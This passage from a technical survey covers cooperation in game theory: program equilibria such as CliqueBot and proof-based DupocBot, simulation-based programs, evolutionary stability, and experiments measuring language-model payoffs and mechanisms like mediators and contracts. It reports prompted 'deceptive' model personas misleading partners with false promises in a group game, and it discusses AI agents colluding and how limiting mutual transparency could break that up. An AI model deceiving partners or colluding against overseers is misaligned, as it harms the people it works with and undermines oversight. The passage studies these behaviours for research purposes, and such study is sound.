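*Selective punishment* brings the threshold back to 1/3 by punishing only the player who defected. That player must cooperate while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. With the standard payoffs, one round of this is enough. A defector earns 3 and then −1, instead of 2 and then 2, so defecting is worse than cooperating if δ is above 1/3. A player who cooperates against a defector loses 1 but gets 3 in the next round, so even a player who fears that the partner will defect does better by cooperating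 than by defecting too.

This strategy also handles mistakes well. A single error lowers each player's payoff by an average of 2, compared with 3 under win-stay, lose-shift. But the players must agree on who defected, and in Chassang and Takahashi's version they defect forever if both deviate in the same round. If each player errs independently in 1% of rounds, that happens about once in 10,000 rounds.

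The sucker's payoff, which a player receives for cooperating alone, affects grim trigger's threshold only when payoffs are uncertain. Lowering that payoff from −1 to −2 raises the threshold for surviving uncertainty from 1/2 to 3/5 under grim trigger and from 1/3 to 1/2 under selective punishment. In Heller and Mohlin's model, the same change makes cooperation possible among agents who see only their partners' past actions. A lower sucker's payoff can therefore protect cooperation among strangers while weakening it between long-term partners.

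## Programs that read each other's code

In a repeated game, a player responds to defection in a later round, but a program that can read its opponent's code can respond in the same round, before either side has acted. Preston McAfee described this possibility in 1984, and several researchers later rediscovered it. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a program.

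### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The early papers all use the same program, now often called CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 2. If only one does, CliqueBot defects and the other player earns at most 0.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure if the others punished it. These payoffs needn't be fair. Suppose Alice's program cooperates 60% of the time and Bob's always cooperates, as long as each finds the agreed code when it reads the other. Alice earns 2.4 and Bob earns 0.8. Bob accepts this because any other program would leave him with 0 or less.

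Mutual CliqueBot, unlike mutual DupocBot, is a strict equilibrium, so it survives all the usual refinements. It also tolerates many errors. Suppose the opponent submits some other program with probability *e*. CliqueBot never cooperates with a different program, so it earns at least 2(1 − *e*), while any alternative earns at most 3*e*. CliqueBot is therefore a best reply whenever *e* is at most 2/5, whatever else is in the library. Adding DupocTrollBot to the library removed any such guarantee for mutual DupocBot.

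However, two CliqueBots stop cooperating if their code differs by even one character. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a CliqueBot written in C++ and one written in Python defect against each other. Refinements miss this weakness because they test whether a player would want to submit a different program. Two developers who want to cooperate but each write their own CliqueBot both earn 0. Either could fix the problem by adopting the other's version, but if both did so at once, the versions would still differ.

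### How DupocBot cooperates with itself

DupocBot avoids this problem by looking for a proof of what its opponent will do, so differences in spacing or programming language don't matter. Surprisingly, it cooperates with itself. Each copy cooperates only after proving that the other will, so seemingly both should fail to find a proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

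The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Take any statement P. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then P is true." Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence.
2. Suppose L is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Putting this together with L gives a proof of P.
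3. By assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, P is true.
4. Step 3 is exactly what L asserts, so the system has proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". If P has a proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication because it follows directly from DupocBot's code. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

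A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. It also covers two different programs with different limits, as long as each cooperates once it proves that the other will, and both limits are large enough. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a sufficient limit exists for DupocBot but don't calculate it. DupocBot defects against DefectBot at every limit. A developer could therefore end cooperation just by cutting the computing budget until the limit is too low, but a low limit never lets an opponent exploit DupocBot.

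The same logic can produce defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though this rule sounds more lenient. A proof that CupodBot defects against itself would make it defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

Duclaux and colleagues solved an open problem by showing that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, getting −1. In their proof system, exchanging the names of the two actions turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. CupodBot is DupocBot with the names exchanged, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

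Even specialists can misjudge such programs from their descriptions. One called DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent if the limit on its proof search is high enough. A proof that DIMCID defects would show that "DIMCID cooperates" is false, and a false premise implies anything, including the opponent's defection. DIMCID would therefore defect if it found such a proof, and Löb's theorem guarantees that one exists.

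### Simulating the opponent

DupocBot can cooperate only with opponents it can prove things about, which may exclude large neural networks. Running the opponent's program is often easier, but two programs that each run the other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple fix: a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program to see how it would play against it, then copies that action.

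When two such programs meet, each one starts another simulation with probability 1 − ε. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 if ε is 1%. Eventually one program in the chain cooperates without simulating, and every program before it copies that choice, so both players cooperate with certainty.

Suppose the opponent defects with probability *q*. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *q*). With the standard payoffs, the opponent's expected payoff is 2 − *q*(2 − 3ε), so defecting never raises it if ε is at most 2/3.

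The two repairs treat slightly unreliable opponents very differently. If an opponent's code makes it defect at random 5% of the time, DupocBot can't prove that the opponent will cooperate, so DupocBot always defects. With ε at 1%, the simulating program defects against the same opponent only 4.95% of the time. That preserves most of the cooperation and still deters deliberate defection, since the opponent earns 1.90 instead of 2.

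### Whether the repairs work together

Two developers may choose different repairs, but Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that DupocBot and the simulating program cooperate. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's action. So if the simulating program's cooperation is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem then implies that both programs cooperate.

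The result extends to two more programs. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. PrudentBot requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with it and another that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Any two of the four programs cooperate and form a Nash equilibrium, whereas CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Because the simulating program cooperates with probability ε even with DefectBot, PrudentBot has to be adjusted to allow that much cooperation, or it will defect against the simulating program.

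CooperateBot can spread by chance among DupocBots, so PrudentBot is attractive because it defects against CooperateBot. If players could choose only CooperateBot, DefectBot or a PrudentBot that cooperates with itself, both choosing PrudentBot would be a strict equilibrium, because a player who switched to CooperateBot would earn −1 and one who switched to DefectBot would earn 0.

But Oesterheld's 2022 proofs don't account for limits on proof length, and PrudentBot's behavior depends on those limits. To show that a proof-searching opponent defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must prove that the opponent's search fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the length limit of the opponent's search. Duclaux and colleagues show that if it doesn't, PrudentBot defects against DupocBot, CIMCIC and even itself.

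### Three or more players

With three players, a simulating program has to run two opponents, each of which runs two more. If ε is 1%, this process has only about a 1% chance of ever finishing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving each program a list of random numbers as input. If the first number is below ε, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the players' programs on copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. All the simulations then stop at the same number. The programs in effect play a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, and they can respond to its whole history.

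If all players use one public list, these programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than it could secure under punishment. They do this by responding to behavior, so changing a comment in the code does no harm.

If each player has a private list, they simulate different histories and can't always coordinate a punishment. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates can share 30 gold pieces equally, getting 10 each. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If the other two both hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. If a pirate defects three-quarters of the time, each of the others can arrange to hire a lawyer with the same probability, but their simulations are independent, so both do so only 9/16 of the time. The defector then averages 10.75, more than the equal share. Defecting in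 response doesn't deter the pirate either. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs that reliably finish can sustain the equal split.

Private lists are enough when each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs is such a game. Where a public list is needed, developers also have to agree on which one to use and on the value of ε. As Oesterheld told Filan, programs with slightly different values of ε still finish, but they no longer correspond to a repeated game.

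### A library of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues tested what happens when many kinds of program compete. Their main library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that run their opponents:

- TitForTatBot copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
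- EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or pass a further test.

The equilibria form three components. Duclaux and colleagues describe them by their 21 extreme equilibria, which can be mixed to produce all the others. Within a component, each player can independently use any of the strategies listed for it.

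| Chance of mutual cooperation | Extreme equilibria | Strategies at the corners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | DupocBot; 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot; 2/3 TitForTatBot and 1/3 DupocBot; or 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DupocBot |
| 11/18 | 1 | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot |
| 0 | 4 | DefectBot; or 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot |

DefectBot exploits CooperateBot, and OBot exploits TitForTatBot. These two incentives to deviate determine the shape of the cooperative component. If an opponent submits CooperateBot with probability *c*, TitForTatBot with probability *t* and DupocBot otherwise, DefectBot earns 3*c* and OBot earns 2*c* + 3*t*. Neither payoff can exceed 2 in equilibrium. When *c* is 2/3, *t* can be at most 2/9, so DupocBot must have probability at least 1/9. OBot ties with the cooperative programs along one edge of the component, so the index of +1 from the three-program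 game doesn't automatically carry over.

The partly cooperative equilibrium is easy to invade, because a few DupocBots can spread in it. DupocBot earns 1.5 against the equilibrium mixture, the same as each of the three programs in the mixture. But DupocBot earns 2 against another DupocBot, while the mixture earns only 0.83 against DupocBot.

Duclaux and colleagues then ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting populations, and all of them reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, with final shares from 15% to 100%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived in 955 runs. The simulations did not include the drift that can gradually reduce DupocBot's share.

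Changing the library mattered little for which equilibria existed but more for whether populations reached the cooperative ones.

| Library | Extreme equilibria | Populations reaching full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CupodBot | 21 | 100% |
| Eight programs | 21 | 100% |
| Ten, with DupocTrollBot and CupodTrollBot | 35 | 97.5% |
| Twelve, with CIMCIC and DIMDID as well | 69 | 100% |

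CupodTrollBot treats CupodBot as DupocTrollBot treats DupocBot. When DupocTrollBot is present, DefectBot has an advantage over DupocBot. When DupocBots are rare in a population of mostly DefectBots and OBots, they gain only when they meet each other, so their numbers recover extremely slowly. In 23 of the 25 runs that didn't reach cooperation, the population was still defecting at the end of the simulation.

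CIMCIC restored full cooperation because it acts like DupocBot toward all eight original programs, but DupocTrollBot doesn't recognize it. A second cooperative program with different code was enough to defeat the targeting. (DIMDID is CIMCIC with the two actions exchanged.)

### Outcomes that depend on an open question

Two entries in the eight-program payoff table are uncertain. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove that DBot will cooperate, which requires proving that DupocBot's own search fails against DefectBot. The search does fail, but a proof that it fails may be longer than the search limit allows. The same problem arises with EBot.

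Duclaux and colleagues found that 9 of the 78 pairings among their twelve programs depend on an open question in logic. A proof system can prove that it contains no contradiction of up to *n* symbols, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about *n* symbols. They settled the other 69 pairings. The whole formalization takes about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote over two months.

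The results above assume that proofs of failure don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, DupocBot cooperates mutually with both DBot and EBot. The eight-program game then has two more equilibria, in which mutual cooperation occurs about 52% and 29% of the time. The fully cooperative component doesn't change, but only 95.9% of the simulated populations reach it, and the rest are still defecting at the end.

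### When programs misread each other

AI systems will rarely have perfect information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied programs that receive only a probability for each of the eight possible opponents. The probabilities are higher for programs similar to the actual opponent, with similarity judged by either behavior or code structure. Each program cooperates only if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, called its *caution* level. *Transparency* is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the probabilities remove.

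At each caution level from 0.5 up, full cooperation becomes possible at a sharp threshold:

| Caution | Transparency needed, similar behavior | Transparency needed, similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a caution of 0.8 and similarity based on behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 leads to mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

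The thresholds limit how much misreading is compatible with cooperation. At a caution of 0.8, up to 52% of the uncertainty can remain, which is a transparency of 0.48. If a detector names one of the eight programs and its errors fall evenly on the other seven, that transparency corresponds to being right about 74% of the time. A transparency of 0.14 corresponds to being right 43% of the time, and 0.66 to about 85%.

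A less cautious program tolerates more misreading, but it may cooperate with an opponent that defects. At a caution of 1, any doubt about the opponent's identity ends cooperation.

Cooperation rates can't show how close a population is to the threshold, because a population cooperates fully even when it is just above it. Just below the threshold, a population usually defects completely. In three narrow ranges of low transparency, populations instead cycle endlessly, with mutual cooperation about 20% of the time. Anyone relying on the cooperation would need to measure how far the programs' accuracy in identifying each other is above the threshold.

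For someone trying to prevent collusion, reducing what the agents can learn about each other to below the threshold would break it up. But these thresholds again rest on the assumption that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency at the higher caution levels, so hiding more information could make collusion possible again.

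## Running the tests on payoffs measured from language models

Researchers can work out the payoffs of DupocBot and its rivals from their code, but they have to measure a language model's payoffs. They let models play one another and record the averages in a payoff table. Each row is something a developer could deploy, such as a model, a prompt or a *persona* (a short instruction about the character the model should adopt). As in a program game, the players are the developers, but here they can switch only among the measured options.

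The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the game, its wording, the number of rounds and the model's settings.
2. Play every option against every option, including itself, many times.
3. Average the payoffs for each pairing.
4. Run the tests on the resulting table.
5. Draw new samples from the recorded games at random, allowing repeats, and run the tests again on each resampled table. The share of draws that give the same verdict shows how much it depends on which games happened to be played.

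The averaging in step 3 can change which game the table describes. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, the prompt described a 70% chance of another round after each one, but every game ran for 30 rounds. The first three rounds carry 66% of the weight in the game as described, but 10% in a plain average over 30 rounds. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds and weighted each by the chance of reaching it. They warn against the plain average.

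### A table of three personas

The communication study gave the model Gemma-3-12B one of three personas. The neutral one only maximizes its own payoff. The benevolent one cares equally about its opponent's payoff and doesn't want to deceive, but defends itself against exploitation. The deceptive one may mislead its opponent. Each pairing played 15 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages and 15 without, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and inverting 10% of actions. The study gives this table of the row persona's average payoff per round:

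| | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The table above is unlabeled, but it is consistent with the games with messages. In those games, replicator dynamics led to a single end state, the benevolent persona, which was stable in 70% of 2,000 resampled tables. Without messages, the neutral persona was a stable end state in 86% of resampled tables and the deceptive persona in 26%. Neither is stable in the table above, because the benevolent persona earns more against each of them than that persona earns against itself.

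The benevolent row has the highest number in every column, so benevolence strictly dominates the other two personas, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose it. That equilibrium is strict and evolutionarily stable and has an index of +1, and benevolence remains a best reply at any error rate. No equilibrium in the three-program game did as well on these tests.

But this equilibrium involves little cooperation. With messages, benevolent agents intended to cooperate only 33% of the time. Their play most resembled a version of tit-for-tat that retaliates for longer, which lowers payoffs when a tenth of all actions are mistakes. Two benevolent agents earn 1.90 each, while two neutral agents earn 2.33. Without the deceptive persona, the table is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which benevolence is the defecting strategy, with T = 2.34, R = 2.33, P = 1.90 and S = 1.84. Selection therefore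 favors benevolence and lowers the population's average payoff.

### How sampling error can reverse a verdict

The dominance of the benevolent persona also depends on a payoff difference of 0.01. If the benevolent persona earned 2.32 instead of 2.34 against the neutral persona, both players choosing neutral would be a second strict equilibrium. Neutral would then be the better choice whenever more than six-sevenths of opponents were neutral and the rest benevolent.

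The 70% figure gives a rough estimate of how many games the test would need. The benevolent persona is stable if it earns more against itself than the neutral persona earns against it, and the measured difference is 0.06. If sampling errors are roughly normal, a difference of 0.06 that keeps its sign in 70% of draws has a standard error of about 0.11. Reducing that to 0.03, half the difference, would take about 220 games per pairing instead of 15. If the other comparison is equally noisy, confirming a difference of 0.01 would take nearly 8,000.

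Playing more games helps only if the payoffs really differ. CooperateBot and DupocBot earn exactly the same against DupocBot. If an experimenter measured those payoffs with a little random noise, mutual DupocBot would appear to be a strict equilibrium in about half of all experiments and no equilibrium in the rest, however many games each included. The index is more reliable in this case because it doesn't depend on which of two tied payoffs is measured as higher. In the persona table, treating 2.33 and 2.34 as equal gives the all-neutral equilibrium an index of 0, so a tiny change in payoffs can remove the equilibrium.

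Simulating evolution adds another source of sampling error. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models from three providers to write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles, then converted them into Python. Populations of 12 agents evolved until one attitude took over. In an initial set of 100 simulations, noise seemed to make cooperation more common for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the default prompt. With 500 simulations, noise made cooperation about 6 percentage points less common, and Zúñiga Bolívar attributes the earlier result to sampling error. Extra simulations don't show what would happen with a new batch of strategies, so the conclusions apply only to the batch each model wrote.

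### Newcomers in a group

The communication study also tested invasion in a group of four. In each round, an agent either harvests apples, which the harvesters share, or cleans up pollution and earns nothing. At least two agents must clean to stop pollution from rising. The table shows the average payoffs per round when one newcomer joins three residents of another type.

| Newcomer and residents | Newcomer, with messages | Each resident, with messages | Newcomer, no messages | Each resident, no messages |
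|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Neutral among benevolent | 1.50 | 2.39 | 4.03 | 1.72 |
| Benevolent among deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 1.86 | 2.64 |

Messages protect benevolent residents from a neutral newcomer but make them easier for a deceptive one to exploit. Deceptive agents had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. Residents facing a deceptive newcomer cleaned 71% to 78% of the time with messages, up from 62% or 63% without. An agent in the two-player game can stop cooperating with a partner that lies, but an agent that stops cleaning in the group game hurts everyone.

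The test for evolutionary stability compares a newcomer's payoff with what residents earn in groups without a newcomer, because most residents are in such groups when newcomers are rare. So a newcomer that earns more than the residents in its own group may still fail to spread. No group with a single newcomer collected more than 11.5 apples per round, and an equal share of that is less than 3. A deceptive newcomer earning 7.13 would therefore very probably spread among benevolent agents.

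### Comparing ways to support cooperation

CoopEval compares several ways of changing a game so that selfish players can cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
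- A public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other.
- A trust game, in which one player invests and the other can keep the returns.

In the unmodified games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues then added repetition, reputation, a mediator or a contract. The scores below run from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation. The first column is the average when all six models are equally common, and the second is the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics.

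| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In individual games, cooperation after selection was between 90% and 100%. Replicator dynamics reduced the shares of models that earned less, such as GPT-4o when it failed to use the mediator, but didn't change the models themselves.

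The theorem behind CoopEval guarantees only a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, one whose strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame (Selten 1965). Universal defection is also subgame perfect under all the mechanisms. For the versions of repetition and reputation used in the experiments, which showed agents only the last three rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

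The mediator and the contract in their proof pass stricter tests. If both players delegate to the mediator, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player's payoffs are:

| | Delegate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating weakly dominates defecting and strictly dominates cooperating directly. Mutual delegation is a strict equilibrium, and delegating remains a best reply at any error rate. The only other equilibrium is mutual defection, which is not perfect because it uses a weakly dominated strategy. Its index is 0, since the indices sum to +1 and the strict equilibrium has index +1. But if delegating reduced a player's payoff even slightly, mutual defection would become strict, as it did when DupocBot's proof search reduced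 its payoff.

The contract supports cooperation even more strongly. Suppose each player who cooperates collects 2 from the other. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Once both players accept this contract, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, and it survives any payoff changes smaller than 0.5. Rejecting the contract can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, because accepting makes no difference if the other player rejects it. But accepting weakly dominates rejecting, so this equilibrium isn't perfect either.

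Mediation and contracts, the two mechanisms that can make cooperation a dominant choice, also scored highest. Repetition and reputation leave many more equilibria, so agents have to work out which one their partners are playing. This difference is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the ranking, because the models had to propose and vote on their own mediators and contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation weakly dominant. Some models also failed to choose a dominant action. For example, GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was dominant but still randomized to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde cautions that other versions of the same mechanisms could produce a different ranking.

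The experiments are better suited to comparing mechanisms than to testing a particular equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times. They say individual results may not be statistically significant, so they rely on totals across many combinations. These totals don't help with an equilibrium test, which has to compare individual entries in a payoff table.

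### Models that write programs for each other to read

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi-K2 write Python programs that could read their opponents' code. After each match, each side saw the other's program and wrote a new one, for ten matches in all. One type of agent only maximized its payoff, a second also had to avoid deception and exploitation, and a third had instructions to deceive when that helped.

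The results depended on the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, replicator dynamics had two stable states, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, two players collect colored coins on a grid, and each earns 1 for a coin of its own color but loses 2 when the opponent takes one. The pure payoff maximizers took over this game from every starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that tit-for-tat is easy to program and that reciprocity on a grid is much harder.

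The programs also used each other's code less than the theory of program games would suggest. They analyzed it most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied mainly on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. Their cooperation was therefore closer to ordinary reciprocity than to DupocBot's proof-based cooperation, so the results on mistakes in repeated games are probably a better guide to the weaknesses of the programs' cooperation.

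### Differences that should not matter

Han and colleagues tested five models with rescaled payoffs, and the scale affected some models' cooperation rates much more than others'. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate varied least, from 37% to 45%, and Grok 4.20's varied most, from 27% to 91%. The scale also changed the effect of personas. The next table shows how many percentage points higher each model's cooperation rate was when its prompt included "You are cooperative" than when it included "You are selfish".

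| Model | Payoffs multiplied by 0.1 or less | Payoffs multiplied by 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the smallest scales, all five models cooperated more often when told to be selfish. Han and colleagues list several possible explanations, including unfamiliar decimal numbers and differences in training, but their experiment can't show which are correct. A payoff table for the "cooperative" and "selfish" personas would therefore describe different behavior at different scales. Resampling the games wouldn't reveal the problem, because every game in the sample would use the same scale.

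Other details of the prompt can have similar effects. Four of the five models were most sensitive to the payoff scale when prompted in English. Tewolde reports that models cooperate more when told their opponent is similar to them, but it makes little difference whether the similarity score comes from a meaningful comparison or is arbitrary.

Models from different providers also behave differently in the same game. In Zúñiga Bolívar's first study, cooperative strategies were the most common winners in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style. With the default prompt and equal starting numbers of each attitude, aggressive strategies took over in 14% of populations for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in about 2% for each of the other three models. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash was as large as the gaps between providers, so the provider alone is a poor predictor of how a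 model will play.

That study also left open whether the models differed in their strategies or in their ability to turn them into code. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, removed this difficulty by using one model, GPT-5.4 Mini, to turn strategies from four Chinese laboratories into code. The laboratories still differed. The share of populations that aggressive strategies took over was 1% for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

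Changing the converter for about a tenth of the strategies changed which attitude won most often in 5 of 12 combinations. Cooperative strategies now won most often in nine combinations, up from six. In all five changes, the lead passed between cooperative and neutral strategies that had nearly tied, while the share of aggressive takeovers moved by at most 4 percentage points. So the finding that aggressive strategies rarely win is much more secure than any claim about whether cooperative or neutral strategies win more often.

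### Whether a fixed model is a strategy

A strategy specifies the probability of each action after any history of play. A model's weights, exact prompt and sampling settings together determine those probabilities, so the combination is a strategy, whether or not the model reasons about the game. The weights alone are not enough, because the same model responds differently to different descriptions of the same game.

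An analyst could instead treat the wording as part of the game, with chance choosing the language, the payoff scale and the framing before play begins. A model with fixed settings is then a single strategy for this larger game, but its average payoff may not show how its results differ between wordings. Suppose persona A earns 0.3 more than persona B with one wording and 0.2 less with another. If the two wordings are equally common, A earns 0.05 more on average and may pass every test, but a developer who knew that the second wording was in use would still switch to B.

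Wording can also cause correlated mistakes, which most refinements don't account for. For example, an unfamiliar payoff scale can change the behavior of two copies of a model with the same prompt at the same time.

When agents rewrite their programs between matches, as Kimi-K2 did, each program is a strategy for one match and a single move in the longer game made up of all the matches. The strategy for that game is the whole process of reading, learning and rewriting. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner averaged payoffs over all ten matches, so their table compares these processes. A stable state in the table therefore doesn't show that any particular program is stable.

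Even a model's name may not identify the strategy precisely. Zúñiga Bolívar reached the Chinese models through a gateway that controlled which server ran them and at what numerical precision. A developer who wants a measured equilibrium to apply to a deployed system has to keep the model version, prompt and settings fixed, or remeasure the payoffs when any of them changes.

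## Retraining and fine-tuning

A model update replaces one strategy with another that may cooperate less. More training might then restore cooperation or erode it further. Game theorists have proved which equilibria attract players who learn from their payoffs, and experimenters have measured how training affects cooperation between language models.

### Which equilibria attract learning players

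The main theorems cover a family of learning rules called *follow the regularized leader*. Each player keeps a running score for every strategy, based on what that strategy earned or would have earned in each round, and plays high-scoring strategies more often. A penalty called a regularizer stops the player from committing to one strategy too early. In the best-known of these rules, exponential weights, a strategy's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score. Replicator dynamics are the continuous-time version of this rule.

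*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) proved that strict equilibria attract players who use these rules and that mixed equilibria don't. For any probability below 100%, play that starts close enough to a strict equilibrium has at least that probability of staying close and converging to it. This holds even if players see only the payoffs they receive, provided they adjust by smaller and smaller amounts over time. At a mixed equilibrium, a player's strategies earn the same on average but not in every round, so chance results keep pushing the probabilities away from the equilibrium.

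The guarantee covers only small departures from the equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt where the joint venture pays 9 each, suppose a faulty update leaves both agents joining 85% of the time. Joining then earns 7.65 and playing safe earns 7.15, so learning restores the joint venture. If the update leaves them joining only 75% of the time, joining earns 6.75 and playing safe earns 7.25, so learning leads both agents to play safe.

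The three-program game has no strict equilibrium, so we need a result about sets of strategies. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) studies sets formed by listing some strategies for each player and taking all mixtures of them. Such a set is *closed under better replies* if any player who switches to a strategy outside it ends up worse off. Under mild conditions on the learning rule, such a set attracts learning players exactly when it is closed under better replies.

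A set containing only DupocBot isn't closed, because CooperateBot does equally well against DupocBot. If we add CooperateBot, we also have to add DefectBot, which exploits it. If we start with DefectBot, we have to add DupocBot, which does equally well against it, and then CooperateBot, which earns more than DefectBot against DupocBot. The only closed set therefore contains all three programs, so the theorem guarantees nothing about cooperation. Some learning rules may still restore cooperation, as replicator dynamics did from every mixture of the three programs. With the small subsidy suggested earlier, mutual DupocBot would be a strict equilibrium, so every learning rule in the family would converge to it from nearby.

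### Why no rule works for every game

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for a rule that leads players to equilibrium in every game. They considered all rules that move players continuously through the space of strategy profiles, with each move depending only on the current profile. No such rule works for a version of rock-paper-scissors that Kohlberg and Mertens devised. The game's equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments. A rule that drew every starting profile into the loop would in effect shrink a solid shape onto a ring, which is topologically impossible.

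Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this result has two conditions. The game must be *degenerate*, which for two players means that some strategy has more best replies than the number of pure strategies it mixes. The proof also uses a demanding definition of convergence, which treats all the equilibria in a component alike. Without that definition, the trivial rule of choosing one equilibrium and moving straight toward it works in every game. But working out which way to move is as hard as finding an equilibrium, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that always reaches equilibrium has this problem.

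Degenerate games are rare among all possible games, but the three-program game is one because DupocBot has two best replies. Degeneracy alone doesn't make it a counterexample, since its equilibria form a square and a point, not a loop.

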